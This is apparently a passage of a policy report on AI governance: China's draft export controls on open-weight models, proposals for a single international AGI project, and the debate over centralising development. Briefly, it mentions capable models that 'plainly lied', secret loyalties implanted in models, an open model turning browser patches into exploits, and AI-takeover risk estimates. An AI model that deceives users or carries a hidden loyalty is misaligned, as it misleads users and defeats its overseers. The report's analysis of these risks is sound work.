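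Open models are largely exempt from these controls. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told reporters, in answers published by 凤凰网, that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, with approval practically on filing. Kimi K3 is above the parameter limit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten, but neither would face real restrictions because their weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit but gets no exemption because it is closed. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to install a closed model on one foreign customer's computers, but could release an equally capable open model worldwide by filing a form.

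This would be backwards if the only aim were to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. But developers would have to report each release, which would give Beijing a procedure that it could tighten later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that support for openness may be less durable than they believe.

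Beijing's reasons for such a change would influence its effect on safety. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how. A government that mainly feared leaks could stop its companies from publishing but let them keep racing in private, which would make their progress harder for rivals to judge.

### The case for openness

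Restricting the publication of model weights would also make independent research harder. Researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model without asking its developer, whereas METR could examine Anthropic's data only on terms that Anthropic accepted. Open releases still give researchers incomplete access, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

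Open models also reach people whom closed developers have little reason to serve. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava plant by pointing a phone at a leaf, even without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. If all advanced models were closed, a few companies and their governments would decide who could use them. Supporters of openness see that concentration of power as a danger in itself, and one that an agreement among the leading developers could make worse.

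They also question how much danger publishing a model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning what a published model lets people do beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. By that measure, a model that gives instructions available in any library adds very little risk.

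Hacking is a harder case. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test that used security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's programmers work in public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models had reached a similar level of hacking skill six or seven months earlier, by Barry's estimate, but releasing the weights added risk because no company could watch for misuse or close an account. Defenders can use the same model to identify which fixes they need to deliver fastest.

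The marginal-risk argument becomes weaker when every developer uses it, because small increases in risk add up. OpenAI's rule on matching careless rivals has the same weakness. If each release makes 5% more attacks possible than the tools before it, ten releases make 63% more possible. Measuring every release against the tools available on one fixed date would avoid this problem.

### What open-weight developers could agree to

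A limit on training could cover open-weight companies as easily as closed ones, since it applies before there are any weights to publish. But the companies' governments would have to take part. Asia Society expects Chinese officials to show little interest in proposals based on loss of control, and thinks agreements against cyber, biological and chemical misuse have better prospects. China's draft controls are consistent with that view, since they would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code.

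At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the open-weight developers Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined other companies in pledging not to develop or deploy models whose severe risks they could not keep within limits. Each company chose its own limits, though, and nobody could penalise one that set them too high.

Developers could also promise to remove dangerous material from their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models by filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, so filtering is much harder to undo than refusal training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.

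Another possible rule would require developers to delay publishing a model's weights until closed models of the same ability had been in use for six months. This would give closed developers time to notice misuse and others time to repair weak software. Amazon's Ergo, published 175 days after a closed model reached its score, would have had to wait about another week. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had to wait until March 2027. The delay would burden an open-weight company less than a halt to training, but Moonshot would still have lost almost four months of customers' attention while its model aged. The US and Chinese governments would both have to impose the delay on their own developers, because one company that refused to wait could defeat its purpose.

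## Designs for a single joint project

A single joint project is one organisation, shared by several states or firms, that alone builds the most capable AI. Some people prefer this arrangement because, with many developers, one that refuses to slow down can undo an agreement among the rest. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying at Davos that it was always his dream to collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI drew near.

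People usually describe a joint project by naming a famous precedent, which leaves most of the design open. For example, a "CERN for AI" could absorb the existing developers or work alongside them, as Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The table compares four designs with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, which would forbid superintelligence instead of pooling the work on it.

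| | MAGIC | European "CERN for AI" | Intelsat for AGI | US Manhattan Project | MIRI's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs | EU states and like-minded partners | US and eight allies; others can buy in | US | US and China first, then all states |
| Votes | No rule given | No formula given | By equity; US has 52% | US government decides | US and China, by consensus |
| Who pays | Members; no formula | Governments and screened companies | Members, by equity | US taxpayers | US and China |
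| Outside development | Illegal above 10^24 operations | Allowed | Members need approval above 10^27 | Allowed | Illegal for everyone above 10^24 |
| Who holds the weights | One isolated site | Undecided | Founders, in encrypted parts | Undecided | Owners keep existing models |
| Benefits | Shared among members | Shared among participating governments and firms | Profits by equity, with 10% for law-abiding countries | US decides | Existing AI stays in use |
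| Those who stay out | Get no AI chips | Face no penalty | Lose AI trade if they break the training limit | Have no say | Get no AI chips; face force as a last resort |

### One legal developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of the idea, a treaty that would make one laboratory the only place in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computation. Cloud companies would enforce the limit on their customers. The laboratory might be in Singapore, with no internet connection, and its scientists would do compartmentalized work and promise not to join similar projects later.

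MAGIC would first try to build systems that match existing models and that its scientists could prove safe. It would raise capability slowly if that worked and stop if it did not. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be slower and less capable at first, which is why they want a monopoly. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computation for the same reason.

The proposal has no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a system was safe enough to extend. If the United States approved a system and China objected, the laboratory would have no way to settle the dispute. Hausenloy and colleagues also see a conflict between wide membership and security. They suggest that many states could join the moratorium while few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up developing frontier AI in return for a promised share of the benefits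 from research they were excluded from.

### Why CERN was easier

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 because no European country could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists a treaty, stable public funding and independence from industry among the reasons for its success. Each member state sends a scientific and a political delegate to CERN's governing body. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

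CERN could easily publish its results because a new particle gave no member an edge over the others. As Chatham House notes, CERN has concentrated on fundamental science. A better way to train AI has immediate commercial and military value, and publishing it would also help everyone outside the project. CERN's long-term funding and shared machines could carry over to AI, but it offers little guidance on keeping members together when each could profit by leaving with what it had learned.

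The European plans that borrow CERN's name have a different aim. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants a laboratory that would build trustworthy AI and make Europe more competitive. It estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which have roughly the computing power of a million H100s. European countries have now agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It should open in the second quarter of 2027. €1 billion would buy fewer than 17,000 superchips at an assumed €60,000 each, even if the lab spent nothing on staff or electricity.

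*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together without the United States or China, which by its figures control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Neither this plan nor the European one would stop anyone else from developing AI, and if either succeeded, it would add a competitor to the race.

### Intelsat and its weighted votes

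Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains that the US government wanted partners partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

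Members paid and voted according to their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

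The founders reached agreement just two years after Congress passed the enabling law, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the training limit, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

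A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold at least 52/77, or 67.5%, of the remaining votes, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. Only the rule requiring founders' agreement would then stop it from making major decisions alone. Forethought's draft treaty text omits that rule.

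The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take six founders. However, a government could use a kill switch by mistake. If any one of nine governments could shut the project down, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year would be 37%.

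Countries outside the project that kept to the training limit would get cheap access to its models, a promise to respect their sovereignty and part of the 10%. Half of this would be split equally between countries and half by population, so China would get about 1% of the equity. China could also join and buy more. The training limit of 10^27 operations is loose, a thousand times as high as MAGIC's.

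Weighted voting could also work for AI because it gives the leading country a reason to join. America's allies also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, since the United States now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Asian chip factories. But Intelsat's other members could expect their position to improve before the permanent terms were due. Forethought's proposal would allow up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner, to agree on permanent terms, and by then the United States might no longer need its allies.

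### A national project, perhaps with allies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an American military programme with British and Canadian help. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that a huge project can keep a secret. It hid the bomb from the public, but spies inside the project passed the design to the Soviet Union.

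The Manhattan Project also shows how little protection a junior partner may have. Britain sent leading scientists to the project under a 1943 agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are meant to keep a senior partner from shutting out the others in this way.

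The best-known proposal for an AI version is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 recommendation to Congress, mentioned earlier. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in MeriTalk). Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. The plan would fund companies without banning development elsewhere. Even if the US government merged all the American developers, the race with China would continue, and the Chinese government would have an official statement that the US meant to win it.

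An allied project could spread the cost and secure the supply of chips. Forethought argues that such a project would also make AGI harder for one government to misuse, but would involve more bureaucracy and more places where secrets could leak.

### A ban instead of a project

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves a joint project for later. A carefully monitored one could be among the conditions for lifting the treaty's ban, along with years of success in alignment research. MIRI reasons that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever builds it.

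Until then, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and larger ones would be illegal. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to a declared site. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer.

The United States and China would initially form the council in charge, which could act only by consensus. Neither could loosen the limits alone, but each could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this veto by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and take "protective actions" against a violator. These would start with measures such as sanctions and could end with military strikes on data centres. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to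 surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous technology under a single international owner. In March 1946, a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. The group's technical advisers did not think inspectors could adequately police them if national governments ran them. Under their plan, a state that wanted a bomb would have to seize the authority's plants. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports their estimate that such a state would then need about a year to become a serious threat, which would give other states time to respond.

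President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and wanted punishment for violators to be certain. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he added mandatory inspections backed by sanctions, and no country could use its Security Council veto to stop them. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign control over its atomic industry.

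The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working, and Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" before then. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history.

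The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Wu thinks that progress on its bomb probably made Moscow less willing to compromise. A country that expects to catch up soon has reason to prolong talks until it can bargain as an equal.

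### What the leader gives up

A joint AI project would face a similar transition problem, because the leader would give up the most by joining and the developer furthest behind would gain the most. Suppose three developers are racing for a prize worth 100. The race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster in which each of them loses 100, and a joint project would cut that chance to 10%. These numbers are invented, and a joint project might not be safer at all. The table shows each developer's expected payoff.

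| | Chance of winning the race | Value of racing | Project with equal shares | Project with shares matching chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 28 | 20 | 44 |
| Second | 30% | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Third | 10% | −12 | 20 | −1 |

With equal shares, the leader loses 8 by joining, so it will refuse. If shares match each developer's chances of winning, all three gain, so unequal shares can solve the problem if the developers agree on who is ahead. But if they put their own chances at 80%, 50% and 30%, they would demand at least 60%, 33% and 16% of the project, which adds up to 109%.

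Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests sharing ownership of AGI companies without merging them. One or more companies would build AGI under government rules, and investors worldwide could buy their shares. A country could then profit from a rival's success. This would do less to reassure a government that fears military domination, because foreign shareholders have little control over how the host country uses the technology.

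### When a half-formed project speeds up the race

Negotiations can themselves cause developers to speed up. If shares depend on each developer's position when the talks end, each has a reason to improve its position before then. Developers that expect a ban will also want to finish their largest training runs before it begins. Fixing shares in advance, as Forethought's design does, removes the first incentive but not the second.

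A project that forms without its main rival is even more dangerous. If the United States and its allies merged their efforts and tripled the size of their training runs before China had agreed to anything, Beijing would probably see the project as a second Manhattan Project. Forethought accepts that its plan would bring AGI sooner, because it thinks a larger lead would give the project more freedom to slow down at the critical moment. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. If China still refused to join and raced instead, the project would have given up time for safety work without ending the competition.

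One option is to pause development first and merge projects later. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoria and then build a treaty on them. If the talks failed, the world would still have had a pause. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a version in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed set thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would use up little of a seven-month lead, but it may be too short to negotiate a treaty, since Intelsat's much simpler agreement took two years.

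MIRI would start with transparency measures and add restrictions in stages, which limits how much either side can lose at once. Suppose two states each agree to put ten batches of chips under joint control. Each batch a state gives up lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the other state's by 5, so each gains 20 from the full exchange. A state that hands over all ten batches first and gets nothing back loses 30, but if they exchange one batch at a time, it loses at most 3.

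Each state would save 3 by keeping its last lot and would have no further exchanges to lose. If both foresee this, neither has a reason to hand over the ninth lot either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier lot. The exchange needs a lasting benefit worth more than 3 that a cheater would forfeit. Dividends and access to the project's models could provide it.

Joint control of chips could also deter countries from leaving. MIRI suggests that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, or that new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running. Neither method would work on hidden chips without these controls. Chips are still a better place to start than models or training methods, because a state can take back its chips if the deal collapses, but not the knowledge it has shared.

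## One project compared with many

Supporters of a joint project usually want it to be the only one building the most capable AI, to include every major power, and to put caution before speed. An arrangement can have any one of these features without the others.

| Arrangement | Single | Global | Run for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US national project racing China | Only within the US | No | No |
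| A world treaty that pools chips and sets no speed limit | No | Yes | No |
| A cautious public laboratory competing with private firms | No | No | Yes |
| Many firms worldwide under one enforced limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| A world monopoly that builds as fast as it can | Yes | Yes | No |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a national project in which the US government would take control of domestic AI development, perhaps by merging the companies, and then speed it up. That would end the race among American firms but not the one with China.

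The idea of the cautious public laboratory comes from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. UChicago News reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private competitors to take more care too, and Switzerland is advancing a similar idea. Public ownership alone does not provide any of the three features. In June 2026, Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Owning shares in five competing companies would not by itself stop them from competing.

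The term "single project" needs a definition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, asks whether the West should merge its AGI projects or close all but one. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which model are already a form of centralisation. The reply was that several companies under such rules would still hold the technology separately, which matters to anyone who fears concentrated power.

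### Eight differences

| | Many developers today | One project run for safety | Could common rules do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Rivals push one another | Its leaders choose | Mostly, if inspectors can measure speed |
| Effort spent on safety | Costs ground in the race | Depends on the budget | Partly |
| Safety findings | May be trade secrets | Colleagues can share them | Yes, if the law requires disclosure |
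| Theft | Several targets, unevenly guarded | One target, which attracts stronger attacks | Partly |
| Stopping after a warning | Every developer must stop | One order is enough | Yes, if a government can order a halt |
| Methods | Several independent bets | One plan, unless leaders protect alternatives | They can preserve today's variety |
| Outside criticism | Rivals have the skill and motive | Few outside experts remain | They can preserve rivals' scrutiny |
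| Control over the result | Several companies and governments | Whoever controls the project | They can keep control divided |

Merging labs into one project can speed up development or slow it down. In Gan's model, research speed at a given level of capability rises with the square root of computing power. If a project pooled the chips of three equal labs and still spent half of them on research, the model's formulas imply that it would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. Bureaucracy might slow the project down, but not necessarily at the dangerous moments. The project would be safer only if its leaders used their freedom from domestic rivals to go slowly.

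That freedom would also let them spend more on safety, since no domestic competitor could take their customers in the meantime. But a monopoly's safety budget still depends on its sponsors' patience. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight in the 1980s, yet the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that the agency had cut its safety and quality-control staff. A law could require competing labs to spend more on safety, but in Gan's model they partly offset the increase by doing more capability research. When the share of computing power they put into safety rises from 5% to 25%, the share they put into capability research rises from 50% to 75%.

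Competing companies have commercial reasons to keep useful safety techniques to themselves. One reader in the LessWrong discussion observed that the safety research these companies did publish was mostly far from any product. Sharing a complete solution to alignment would give competitors valuable intellectual property. A merger removes that obstacle, but if the merged project separates its staff into isolated groups to guard against spies, those groups can't learn from one another.

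The same reader used invented numbers to illustrate the risk of theft. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project. If it split its effort among three separate companies, its chance of stealing from each might fall to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. By the same arithmetic, the three companies together would be as safe as the single project only if each reduced its own chance of theft to below about 21%.

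The calculation assumes that any of the three models is worth stealing and that the defences fail independently. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a central project would attract more serious attacks and attract them sooner. The project could also have more staff than the companies it replaced, and any employee could leak information. In the discussion, one of them expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at level four of the five-level security scale mentioned earlier, and perhaps at level five.

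A single project is easier to stop than several because fewer people have to agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a national project which found its own strategy too dangerous could turn to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. But if politicians created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it harder to explain a pause, even with a larger lead.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper also suggests letting technical staff start an emergency pause and giving a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse the next training run.

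Nuclear fusion is the discussion's main example of lost variety. One reader argued that progress slowed drastically after one faction won most government funding for ever larger tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine hot gas with magnets. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so centralisation may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it. The history doesn't settle which reader is right, but it shows how a monopoly can hide its mistakes, since nobody learns whether the alternatives would have worked if they are never funded. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, but this would protect variety only while the project's leaders kept funding those teams.

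Merging companies into one project would weaken outside criticism for a similar reason. Competing companies have both the expertise to examine a rival's system and a motive to announce its faults. After a merger, most people with that expertise would work for the project or depend on it. National rivalry makes this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A project shared with allies might be more open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges that an allied public-private partnership would have clear advantages in transparency, debate and decision-making over a project run by one country.

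If AI becomes powerful enough, the most important difference between one project and many is who controls the result. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could then grow into a de facto world government. Having several competing projects offers some protection against this, but only while none of them gets far ahead.

### How much comes from being single?

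Gan's model makes it possible to separate the benefit of having one project from the benefit of a common rule. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. With one lab, N is 1, the second term disappears, and the condition becomes r. Labs under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff use exactly the same condition.

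| Arrangement | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab alone | 69 months | 6% |

All five rows keep safety research at 5% of computing power. The 4.1% given earlier for a common rule assumes a share of 25%.

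The common rule and the single lab produce the same result because the total danger in these rows doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds danger of its own, the single lab does slightly better. Gan's formulas then imply that it would take 55 months and run a risk of about 4%. The single lab would reduce the risk by 71 percentage points, and the common rule by 69. All these figures assume that racing carries a 75% risk. If that risk were 25%, a common rule would still cut it to about 4%, but the externality would account for more of the difference, on average, than the contest for leadership. A limit that binds every lab addresses both causes without a merger.

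The limit has to be strict and apply to every lab. If it can delay AI by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace while the other two remain unrestricted, the risk falls only to 57%.

Gan finds a third way to reach the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would weigh all the danger its research added. This is almost the opposite of a sealed central project. It would work less well in practice, because labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

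A single project needs enforcement too. It stays single only if someone can find and stop secret training elsewhere, which requires the same chip tracking and inspections as a limit on many developers. Members may also cheat. One reader doubted that governments would put more effort into a shared US-Chinese project than into secret projects of their own, which could use everything their scientists learned in the shared one.

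A single project does have one advantage that the model leaves out. Its leaders could slow down because a result looked odd, without first agreeing with a competitor on how to measure speed or capability. Rivals need a measure they all accept before they can follow a common rule, and every available measure has serious faults.

### Does a team without rivals have any reason to cut corners?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes the expected payoff of one of n similar teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model as

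expected safety × [1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n]

where e again stands for enmity. If n is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the payoff is simply the level of safety. The team has nobody to overtake it, so it chooses complete safety.

This conclusion assumes that a single lab loses little by waiting. Gan's single lab values a success one year away about 3% less than a success today, and it accepts a 6% risk of catastrophe. If its leaders faced an election or a budget deadline and valued the later success 28% less, they would accept a 33% risk by Gan's formulas. If they valued it 63% less, they would accept a 75% risk, the same as three racing labs, so a deadline can increase the danger as much as competition does.

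The model also assumes that the team knows how safe its system is and acts as a single decision-maker. When these assumptions fail, accidents can happen even without domestic competitors, as they have in some state programmes.

Britain had a single nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s, which faced pressure from abroad even without a rival at home. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could prevent one, so it used the Windscale reactors for work they were not designed for, including making tritium for the bomb. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and spread radioactive material across Britain and beyond. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States.

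The Challenger disaster is a better test of a monopoly, because the space race had long since eased. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year at the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, so they may have sincerely thought they were being careful. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

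The 1986 Chernobyl disaster shows how one fault can reach every system in a monopoly. Tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. The designers did not correct the fault in time, and the operators did not understand the danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button. More than a dozen Soviet reactors shared the design. A single AI project could have the same problem on a larger scale if every hospital, army and ministry used copies of one model with a hidden flaw.

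These accidents refute the claim that removing rivals is enough to make a project safe. They don't show that monopolies are more dangerous than competitors. These cases are well known because they were disasters, and Boeing's 737 MAX failed in a competitive market. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals address several of the same failures. Staff would have a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, and different people would estimate and manage the risks. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' warning, but nobody independent could stop the launch.

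### The case for centralising

The strongest argument in the LessWrong discussion came from a reader who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are safe and some are catastrophic, and nobody can tell which before drawing. If each project carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, five projects together carry a risk of about 23%, even if none of them cuts corners. The reader argued that a safe AGI would not make up for a dangerous one, because destroying people is easier than protecting them. The reader concluded that developers should draw as few balls as possible and use each safe AGI to study the remaining balls before drawing again.

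This argument doesn't depend on racing, so it would hold even if regulation ended the racing. It does depend on the draws being independent and on attack being easier than defence. One of the essay's authors answered that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a single responsible lab could solve alignment, or produce convincing evidence that standard training makes models seek power, and every developer would then have to take notice. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

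The disagreement is partly about timing. In late 2024, the author thought that one good lab outweighed a bad one at the capabilities of the time and would for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. The faster AI approaches that level, the stronger the case for having few projects.

Supporters of a single project can also argue that market pressure is weak. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the reader who made the urn argument noted that many people, the reader included, had switched to more capable models that plainly lied. The essay's author agreed that this was some evidence against a race to the top, but did not expect a government project to do much better by default.

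### The case against

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in one project would be good, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no competitor selling similar models, the project could keep its best systems for itself. A small group could more easily give those systems a secret loyalty (a hidden bias toward the group's interests), because fewer independent experts would be able to discover it. The project would also be closer to the government, so the same people might control both and, at worst, use the project to seize power permanently.

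A constitution for the project could require it to sell access and publish its risk assessments. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a company shares its technology because it would otherwise lose customers, while a monopoly does so only by policy, which it can reverse. They ask what would make the project obey its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Forethought later tried to solve this problem in a plan for an international project, which would divide control among several countries that each have reason to fear the others. The plan still lists concentration of power as a drawback compared with regulated private companies.

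Political capture could happen long before a coup. One reader expected that a project launched under Trump would be led by someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. A common rule also depends on the government, and Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that both arrangements work well only if the government does its job well. But several companies could still choose caution for themselves under a bad regulator, and no other company could do so if a bad director ran the only project.

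They also doubt that a Western merger would ease the race with China. A merger would signal that the US government saw AGI as decisive, and China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American model weights or even blockading Taiwan. If China sped up as much as the United States did, the United States would not gain the larger lead that was supposed to make a pause possible.

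Whether to centralise AI development depends largely on how likely an AI takeover is. As an invented example, suppose centralising cuts the chance of a takeover by a quarter and adds three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should oppose centralising if they put the chance of a takeover at 8%, because it would remove only two points of takeover risk. If they put the chance at 40%, it would remove ten points, and they should support it. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, and they say a higher estimate could change their conclusion. So could evidence that only a central project can be secure enough, or that regulation will fail to restrain the companies.

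Some designs try to combine the benefits of a single project with those of many. A central body could do only the pretraining and the safety tests, while more than five companies adapted its models and sold them. No Western developer could then race ahead by training a larger model, and the central body could not charge monopoly prices or choose how people used the technology. But the central body would still have the most capable model before anyone else, and outsiders would have to make sure that it did only the pretraining and the safety tests.

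One of the essay's authors later said that two projects were probably better than either one or six. A second project could expose the first one's faults and limit its power. But in Gan's model, adding a second lab without a common rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 53%, so even two projects would need an enforced limit on speed.
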